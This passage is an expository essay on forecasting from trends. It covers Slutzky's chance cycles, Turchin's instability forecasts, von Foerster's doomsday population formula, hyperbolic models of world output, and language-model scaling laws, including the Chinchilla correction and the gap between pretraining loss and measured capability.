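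Even spacing can also arise by chance. Kondratiev's institute in Moscow employed the statistician Eugen Slutzky (also spelled Slutsky). According to Franco, Ribeiro and Albuquerque, the institute's work on splitting business cycles into regular waves led to his best-known article. In an expanded English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) took the last digits of winning numbers in a government lottery and added them in groups of ten, moving forward one digit for each new sum. He plotted part of the result against an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two looked alike.

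The digits of π after the decimal point will do in place of a lottery: 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 and so on. The first five add up to 20. Dropping the 1 at the front and adding the 2 that comes next gives 21. Continuing in the same way, and setting out the later sums in rows of eight, produces this:

| Steps | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 23 | 27 | 25 | 21 | 27 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
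| 11–18 | 36 | 30 | 24 | 25 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 26 |
| 19–26 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 24 | 21 | 19 | 23 | 29 |
| 27–34 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 23 | 30 |
| 35–42 | 29 | 22 | 24 | 32 | 26 | 28 | 36 | 33 |
| 43–50 | 31 | 33 | 25 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 16 | 15 |

A forecaster who had only the first 36 sums would find five peaks of 26 or more, at steps 4, 10, 18, 26 and 34. The last three gaps are eight steps each, so someone who believed in an eight-step cycle would expect the next peaks at steps 42 and 50. The first forecast looks good, because the sum at step 42 is 33, just after a peak of 36. But the sum at step 50 is 15, the lowest in the series. The cycle also depends on the cutoff for a peak. Lowering it from 26 to 25 adds a peak at step 14, which breaks the regular spacing.

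The waves appear because neighbouring sums share four of their five digits, so the series can't jump far in one step and has to drift up and down. Slutzky expected the same thing wherever an outcome depends on many past causes, as the size of a crop depends on many days of rain. He found that such a series tends to resemble a few regular waves for several cycles, until the pattern breaks down and another replaces it. One stretch of his data contained six waves of nearly equal length. He warned that people would be tempted to call a series strictly periodic if it was as short as most economic records. The standard test for hidden cycles did not guard against this mistake, because it assumed that successive observations were independent.

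Slutzky thought business cycles existed, and he sided with economists who saw some rough regularity in them. *Chancing an interpretation* (Barnett, 2006) separates a "real" reading of Slutzky's result from a "statistical" one. In the real reading, the economy itself adds up random shocks, which produces actual booms and slumps. In the statistical reading, the economist creates the waves by averaging the data. Both readings are a problem for forecasting, since neither kind of wave has a fixed period.

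At 40 to 60 years each, only about five Kondratiev waves fit between the late eighteenth century and today. Slutzky compared one of his chance series with 93 business cycles from twelve countries. The standard deviation of the lengths was 47% of the average for the real cycles and 49% for the chance ones. If long waves average 50 years and are equally irregular, the length of a single wave has a standard deviation of about 23 years, and an average estimated from five waves is uncertain by about 10 years. A forecast of the next peak would then be wrong by 25 years or more about a third of the time. An error of 25 years is half a wave, so a trough could come when the forecaster expected a peak.

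### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who worked on animal populations before he turned to history, is one of the few theorists of cycles to publish a forecast that other people could check. *Secular Cycles* (2009), which he wrote with the historian Sergey Nefedov, describes long swings between stability and breakdown in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. It explains them with structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone first proposed. In this theory, living standards fall for most people, more and more would-be leaders compete for a limited number of positions, and the state runs short of money and trust. These pressures build up slowly, and then an unpredictable event sets off the unrest.

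In February 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that political instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the following ten years. A computer model lay behind the forecast. It multiplies three quantities to get a Political Stress Indicator:

Ψ = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

The first factor rises when wages fall relative to output per person, when more people live in cities, and when more people are in their twenties. The second rises with the number of elite members and falls with their relative income. The third is the national debt as a share of output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The three factors are multiplied together, so a 50% rise in each more than triples the product.

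Ten years later, in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020), Turchin and Andrey Korotayev, who also fitted hyperbolas to the milestone lists, checked the forecast against an international database of protests. They counted demonstrations and riots of roughly a hundred people or more in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Spain, with data up to 2018. Both had become about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and the other four countries showed a similar rise. Turchin's forecast was right, whereas simply extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong answer, because unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years before 2010, depending on the country.

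It is less clear that Turchin's theory was the reason his forecast succeeded. Turchin and Korotayev deny that the forecast came from counting the years since the last outbreak, and say it came from the model alone. But the letter to *Nature*, most of which Mauldin reprints, also cited American spikes of violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, with another due around 2020, and a coming dip in the Kondratiev wave. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) writes that he had a fully developed model by early 2010 and that the letter had to be very short. The details of the model came out in 2013, so outsiders could not have checked in 2010 which parts of the argument produced the forecast.

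The 50-year cycle is itself weak evidence. Turchin (2012) identified it in a collection of 1,590 violent events in the United States between 1780 and 2010. It rests on three peaks, and therefore on two intervals. The peak expected around 1820 is missing, which Turchin attributes to favourable social conditions, and Chinese records don't show the cycle at all. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), a review of Turchin's book on American history, found his definitions of riots, lynchings, terrorism and mass shootings reasonable but noted that they leave many choices open. The peak "around 1870" has to include the Civil War, which began in 1861.

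The forecast was also loose. Turchin gave no number in 2010, and after decades of decline a return to anything like the historical average would have counted as growing instability. He and Korotayev chose the measure afterwards, although the choice was sensible because revolutions and major government crises are too rare in rich democracies to be useful measures. The unrest was also milder than in the 1960s, when riots dominated the American spike. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. Unrest moved together in five countries, but only the United States and Britain had their own models, and the British one dates from 2017, when the rise was already under way. The 2008 financial crisis or the spread of protest between countries could have raised the numbers everywhere, and the model omits such outside influences. The check supports the direction of the forecast,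 which was surprising at the time, but it doesn't distinguish the theory from these other explanations or support a cycle of fixed length.

Turchin later set himself a harder test in a 2017 blog post, *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He forecast more than 100 deadly events in the United States per five years and more than 5 deaths per million people, and wrote that the theory is wrong if violence doesn't pass these levels by 2025. Five deaths per million is about 1,700 people in a country of 340 million. The event threshold is less demanding. A reader of the post pointed out that most recent events in Turchin's database were rampage shootings, and estimated that these alone were already running at about 70 per five years. Turchin cautioned that the death count is unstable because a single attack as large as the Oklahoma City bombing can produce a spike.

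Turchin has since added a condition, writing in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* that the forecast depends both on the theory being right and on nothing unexpected happening to "derail the prediction". The Covid-19 pandemic was unexpected, and Turchin and Korotayev treated it as one more source of instability, in line with the theory's prediction of epidemics in times of crisis. If an unexpected event had calmed the country, it could have been used to excuse a failed forecast. To prevent this, a forecaster has to list in advance the events that would cancel the forecast.

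## The shape of the curve: hyperbolic, exponential and S-shaped growth

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to the human population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. The forecast was wrong, but the three were far more careful than Adams or McKenna. They followed one quantity in one unit, gave a reason for the shape of their curve, and used a formula that produced a figure for every year, which anyone could compare with the actual population.

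### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The constant, the date and the exponent are free parameters, and the curve typically misses the estimates by about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before 2026.87. In 1960 the next doubling would have taken about 33 years, and in 2016 about five.

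The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but the fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. This leads to the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in a milk bottle quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people, unlike flies, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people.

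Von Foerster and colleagues also ran their formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first human 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. They concluded that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. Panov found a similar contradiction in his milestone formula and responded by placing the origin of life on other planets.

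Going forwards, the formula compares with the actual population like this:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby confirmed this in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still true in 1994. After that the formula's predictions rose far above the actual population. Even with the doomsday date moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, the formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020, which is far too many.

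The formula began to fail much earlier than the population totals suggest. Its growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, which gives 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Population was above the curve in 1968, and the curve took about 25 years to catch up. A plot of growth rates would therefore have shown by about 1980 that the formula no longer worked, even though the totals still seemed to support it into the 1990s.

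Population growth fell because women had fewer children. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the world average as 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. He cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Cohen criticizes the 1960 forecast for not allowing for this choice. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected society to control its numbers. Von Foerster and colleagues did propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to a little over two children, and average family size has since come close to that figure without one.

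According to the subtitle of the 1960 article, population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". This follows from the formula, but a forecast also needs a reason to think that growth will continue in the same way. The argument about cooperation explained only why growth had sped up.

### Why the date is finite

To see why the hyperbolic law, dy/dt = ky², leads to infinity on a definite date, look at 1/y instead of y. By the chain rule,

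d(1/y)/dt = −(1/y²) × dy/dt = −(1/y²) × ky² = −k

So 1/y falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after 1/(ky₀) years, where y₀ is the starting value. At that point y is infinite. The starting growth rate is ky₀, so the time until y becomes infinite is one divided by the starting growth rate. A quantity that follows this law and is growing at 2% a year will become infinite in 50 years.

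Exponential growth, dy/dt = ky, gives d(1/y)/dt = −k/y. Here 1/y falls more and more slowly as y grows, and it never reaches zero.

Growth can be hyperbolic without being proportional to the exact square of size. Roodman writes the general law as dy/dt = sy^(1+B), where B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. For any B above zero, 1/y^B falls at the constant rate sB, so it reaches zero, and y becomes infinite, at a finite date. Growth is exponential only when B = 0. Each doubling takes 1/2^B as long as the one before, which is half as long when B = 1 and 68% as long when B = 0.55, the value Roodman found for the world economy.

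### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of the square in 1993. In Roodman's account, the argument builds on work by the demographer Ronald Lee and has these steps:

1. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.
2. For most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because income per person stayed near subsistence. Population therefore grew in step with technology.
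3. Putting the steps together, the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which means that dP/dt is proportional to P².

Kremer fitted this to a population series that goes back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

Roodman uses a small calculation to show how new ideas speed up growth by making everything else more productive. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough of that output to add one unit to each input. If technology stays fixed, the other inputs and output double each generation, with output going from 1 to 2 to 4, which is exponential growth. If technology also doubles, output rises fourfold in the first generation, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. Reinvestment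 is then four times as large, which takes each input from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

After the 1960s, the link from technology to population growth failed. Richer societies still invested in research, but higher output no longer led them to have more children.

### The world economy since 10,000 BC

Later forecasters turned from population to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, compared two ways of describing GWP over two million years. His best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and became infinite in 2004. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%:

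| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Not named | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

On this view, growth was steady for long periods and occasionally jumped to a faster pace. But each exponential needs a height and a rate, so the sum of four has eight free parameters, while a simple hyperbola has at most three. Hanson also suspected that the 58-year mode only smoothed the transition from farming to industry. He dropped it in the version he preferred, which lets one mode blend gradually into the next. That version fits about as well, but in it industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years and doesn't overtake farming until 2020.

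Hanson then asked how fast a new growth mode might be if the next jump resembled earlier ones. His preferred version gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the sum of four exponentials gives anything from about 18 days to four years. These figures are based on three or four earlier jumps, one of which is the step from growing animal brains to human hunters. Growth since then doesn't support his preferred version. GWP was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and that version had growth speeding up, but the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

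Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the hyperbolic model. In his version, the growth rate of GWP at each instant is sy^B, plus a constant for depreciation, plus a random shock, so a plague or an early invention can change the rest of a simulated history. He fitted four parameters to GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the simulations, GWP reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that GWP never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

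That tiny probability applies only if the model is right, and the date moves a good deal when Roodman changes the data:

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 2047 |
| The same, with three earlier points added | 2041 |
| Earlier points added, and every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| The first series, stopped in 2000 | 2031 |
| World population alone | 2175 |

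Adding 19 years of data moved the projected date 16 years later, to 2047. Because the date moved by nearly as many years as the data added, there is little reason for confidence in it. When Roodman fitted the same model to income per person, the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC.

Roodman also tested the model on past data. For each data point, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 paths forward, and looked at where the real figure fell among them. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulated paths. Instead, the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and all four since 1990 were low. He concluded that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern of growth, and that growth has lately been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

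He doesn't expect output to become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and the economy runs on a limited flow of energy. When he added natural resources that production uses up to the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the fit as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run and may spike or plunge, with AI as the most plausible cause of a spike. This claim is much looser than a predicted date, and it is hard to see what evidence in the next few decades would count against it.

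Roodman's strongest argument is that standard models of the economy produce steady growth because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. If technology instead depends on investment, growth tends to speed up or die away. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, replies in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible models can explain steady growth. In these models each new idea takes more work than the last, so keeping growth constant requires more and more researchers, and it is no surprise that growth has not sped up since 1880. Even steady percentage growth is in dispute. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity rises by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages.

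### The ancient numbers

All of these fits rely on estimates of population and output from thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found that the rest of the premodern data are mostly very unreliable and that the better data sets are slightly at odds with a hyperbola. He thinks a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict a hyperbola if one of its main parameters is estimated from newer data.

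An error in one ancient population figure can reverse the conclusion that growth sped up. Standard estimates are close to 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On those figures, population doubled every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times are 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slowed down. The uncertainty for AD 1 is 75% in the database that Roodman used to weight his data.

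A commenter on Garfinkel's post accepts this point about the years from AD 1 to 1500 but disputes what follows from it, arguing that a series of separate exponentials has more free parameters than Roodman's model and fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best. This is a good objection to Hanson's curve, but it is weaker against Garfinkel, who mainly claims that nobody knows how fast the premodern economy grew.

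In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted human population using data up to 2023. He found roughly exponential growth in early times and a hyperbola only from about 1700, which would reach infinity in 2030. If he is right, the hyperbola describes less than three centuries before growth began to slow in the late 1960s, so it can't support a law covering all of history.

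### Machines that do research

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a stronger claim, that AI systems will improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind this hypothesis need much better support than they have. He gives the example of a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He also cites world population to caution that fast growth often slows.

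Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies put far more people and money into the research. He sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception.

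Harder ideas do slow growth, but they don't by themselves rule out acceleration. Suppose that everyone increases by 1% all the inputs that money can buy, in factories and laboratories alike. Let α be the share of production that depends on those inputs, so that output rises by α% directly. Research also leads to better technology, which raises output by a further 1/β%, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up if

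α + 1/β > 1

because output then rises by more than the inputs did, and reinvesting it makes the next round faster. If the sum is below 1, each round is slower than the one before. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the United States, which makes 1/β about 0.32, so α has to be above 0.68.

This explains why growth once accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. When more food led to more people, extra output could increase labour along with other inputs, so α was high. Since families began to have fewer children, extra output has been able to add machines but not people. Labour accounts for roughly two thirds of production, so α is about one third, and the sum is about 0.65. If machines could do most human work, including research, extra output could again add workers, and α would be close to 1.

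This is the main reply to Thorstad, and others had made it before he wrote. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the singularity was cancelled when population growth slowed, and that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the end of the acceleration to the fall in births and considers whether AI could push growth above 30% a year. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated a threshold of 0.68 for α. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result depends on several very large assumptions, including that gains in knowledge fully make up for the diminishing returns from adding machines. If some necessary work still required people or a scarce material, α would stay lower.

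The condition is a better basis for forecasting than any of the long curves because it identifies what would have to change. The curves also can't be used to predict when that change will happen. If acceleration stopped because higher output no longer led to more people, and will resume when machines can do research, then the date depends on progress in AI, and estimates of the Roman Empire's population don't help predict it.

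### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Most trends in AI look exponential so far. A common objection to extrapolating them is that they are the early part of an S-curve. We can show in two lines why the two are hard to tell apart. Let y follow a logistic curve with ceiling K and early growth rate r.

1. Define E = y/(1 − y/K). Differentiating gives dE/dt = rE, so E is the exponential that the logistic curve follows at the start.
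2. Rearranging gives y = E × (1 − y/K). When y is one tenth of K, y = 0.9E, which is 10% below the exponential.

The shortfall equals the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached, so it is 1% at a hundredth of the ceiling and 50% at half. If a measurement can be off by 20%, the shortfall is smaller than the possible error until the curve reaches a fifth of its ceiling.

In practice the bend is even harder to see, because the forecaster doesn't know E and has to estimate it from the same points. The bend lowers the slope of the fitted line, which hides most of the bend. For example, with seven exact measurements of a logistic curve, spaced one early doubling time apart and ending at a tenth of the ceiling, the best straight line on a logarithmic axis comes within 3% of every point. Ordinary measurement errors would hide misses that small, but four of those doubling times later the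 line is 2.4 times too high.

The same points also can't show that a ceiling is near. When y is 5, a curve with a ceiling of 100 is 5% below the exponential it follows early on, and a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is 0.5% below. Measurements with errors of 10% or more fit both curves and a plain exponential.

Modis holds that every exponential ends as an S-curve. Growth in any physical quantity does have to stop at some point, because all physical quantities have limits, but his rule can't be used to predict when. A ceiling ten times today's level leaves room for a little over three doublings, and one a million times today's level for about twenty.

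Growth also doesn't have to level off the way a logistic curve does. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that world population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, the growth rate falls from the beginning, and in 1968, with about 3.5 billion people, it would have been a third below its early value. The actual rate was at its highest that year. Population may well level off, but a logistic curve would have misdescribed its path. Growth can also overshoot and collapse, as in Roodman's simulation with natural resources, or give way to faster growth, as in Hanson's modes.

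A forecaster who wants to know when a trend will end has to look at what keeps it going. In the case of Moore's law, research productivity fell eighteenfold over 43 years, so companies had to double their research effort about every ten years to keep chips improving at the same pace. How long they can continue this depends on their revenues and the supply of engineers, both of which are easier to estimate than the level at which transistor counts will stop rising.

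## Scaling laws and the growth of computing power

Forecasts based on AI's computing power usually combine a scaling law with a compute trend. Researchers find a scaling law by training many models, varying one input, such as the amount of computing, and measuring the effect. A compute trend is a historical record of how much computing companies bought and used each year. A forecast needs both to hold, because the scaling law doesn't include dates and the trend doesn't show what AI systems can do.

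### Ten times the compute, a ninth off the loss

Most scaling laws predict pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over text the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

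Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they divided the compute well between a bigger model and more text, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

C is the training compute in petaflop-days, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, and C₀ is 3.1 × 10⁸. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%:

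| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5.4 |

Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

This law is a straight line on two logarithmic axes, as Kurzweil's milestone chart is, but its data are much better. The researchers set the amount of compute before they knew the loss, and anyone with enough chips can repeat the runs. The line also held across eight orders of magnitude in compute.

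Nobody had derived the power law from a theory. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory it is hard to know when to trust the law, and that the loss has to level off eventually because no model can predict human text perfectly. Later versions therefore add a floor, L = L∞ + kC^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute C is used. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, finds that different ranges of scale can have different slopes, so it still treats the power law as a local empirical model.

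### Bigger models or more text

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, the model would be about 29 times bigger and trained on about 3.5 times as much text.

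They noticed a contradiction in this advice. With so little new text, the predicted loss would eventually fall below what their own law for limited data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days of computing, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to break down by then. They also guessed that the loss at that point, about 1.7, might be the limit of how predictable language is.

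Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found the mistake two years later. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They got their best results by scaling parameters and text equally, so that 100 times the compute means ten times as much of each. They tested this rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, and also models with 175 and 530 billion parameters, on a wide range of tests.

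The correction also removes most of the contradiction. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the loss falls as D^(−0.095) when the amount of text is the limit. If D grows as C^0.27, the loss falls only as about C^(−0.03). If D grows as the square root of C, the loss falls as C^(−0.048), which is nearly as steep as the main law.

The 2020 team favoured bigger models because, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, larger models reach a given loss with fewer training tokens. Researchers disagree about what went wrong, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes two explanations. Porian and colleagues could reproduce the discrepancy from three details: how the 2020 team counted the computation in the last layer, how it tuned the training procedure at different scales, and how long each run spent "warming up", the opening phase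 in which the training steps gradually get larger. Pearce and Song attributed much of the discrepancy to leaving some parameters out of the count.

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers, out of their parameter counts because the scaling laws came out cleaner that way. This makes model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it does. One of their small models, with two layers and a width of 128, has 393,000 parameters by their count, but its embedding has another 6.4 million. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the embedding adds only 5% to 1.47 billion. The large model is 3,750 times the size of the small one by their count, but about 230 times with the embeddings included.

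Because the data fit a straight line over eight powers of ten, researchers did not notice a systematic error in how they counted one input. The loss forecasts stayed close because a model of the wrong size has only slightly higher loss, but the advice on how to spend money was wrong.

### Doubts about the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, and two of them agreed. The third fitted one formula to all the runs:

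L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, and the other terms are the penalties for a small model and for too little text. With compute fixed, the best split follows in three steps:

1. At the best point, shifting a little compute from text to the model neither helps nor hurts, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. This makes N^α proportional to D^β.
2. Since ND is proportional to C, D can be replaced by C/N, which makes N^(α+β) proportional to C^β.
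3. N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the two inputs grow equally only if α = β.

The published values were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which are not equal. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and fitted the formula again. The two fits lead to quite different advice for Chinchilla's budget:

| | α | β | N grows as | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
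|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | C^0.45 | 33 billion | about 90 |
| New fit | 0.35 | 0.37 | C^0.51 | 73 billion | about 18 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, so the new fit matches the model DeepMind built and the published fit does not. The replication attributed the discrepancy to a faulty fitting procedure and to rounding in the published numbers. It also found the original margins of error implausibly narrow, since achieving them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) makes the more general point that a formula like this has wide margins of error when fitted to few data points.

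*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the rule of equal scaling. But equal scaling minimizes only the cost of training, and a company also pays each time somebody runs the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* shows that a company expecting heavy use should train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule suggests. Many developers now do so.

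### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known demonstration that scaling laws can be used for forecasting is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law only to smaller models, trained in the same way with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

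This was an out-of-sample test over a far greater distance than most forecasts attempt, and the small exponent helped by limiting the effect of estimation errors. If the true exponent is 0.05 and a researcher estimates 0.055, the exponent is off by 10%, but at 10,000 times the compute the forecast loss is off by a factor of only 10^(4 × 0.005) ≈ 1.05, or about 5%.

Loss at a known scale is easy to predict, but the small exponent makes it much harder to predict how much compute models will need to reach a given loss. That calculation raises any error in the loss to the twentieth power, so a 5% error in the loss becomes an error of about two and a half times in the compute. The date at which models will reach that loss is therefore also hard to predict.

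OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It grouped the problems by difficulty, and the forecasts were accurate except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. Other abilities did not follow any curve. One test asks whether a losing bet was a good one at the odds offered. Several earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 got it right.

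Predicting a model's scores on particular tests from its loss remains difficult. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) trained a series of small models and used them to predict how two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight tests. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tests, and the average error on the other four was 6.9 points.

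### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly sudden changes in ability. By 2024 the bigger problem was that abilities could improve a great deal without any change in loss.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss records in late 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

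| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These losses are much lower than those in the earlier table partly because OpenAI measures them on its own code, which is more predictable than web text. Anthropic's index also differs slightly from the public one. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and 174 on Epoch AI's own, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with scores from elsewhere.

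GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on Epoch AI's index of ability. The index rose by 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so 22 points is roughly two years of progress. Most of the difference in ability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

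GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse, so loss ranks the two models in the wrong order. Kaplan worries that if companies agreed to stop at a certain loss, as OpenAI has proposed, the agreement would block GPT-4.5 and allow o3.

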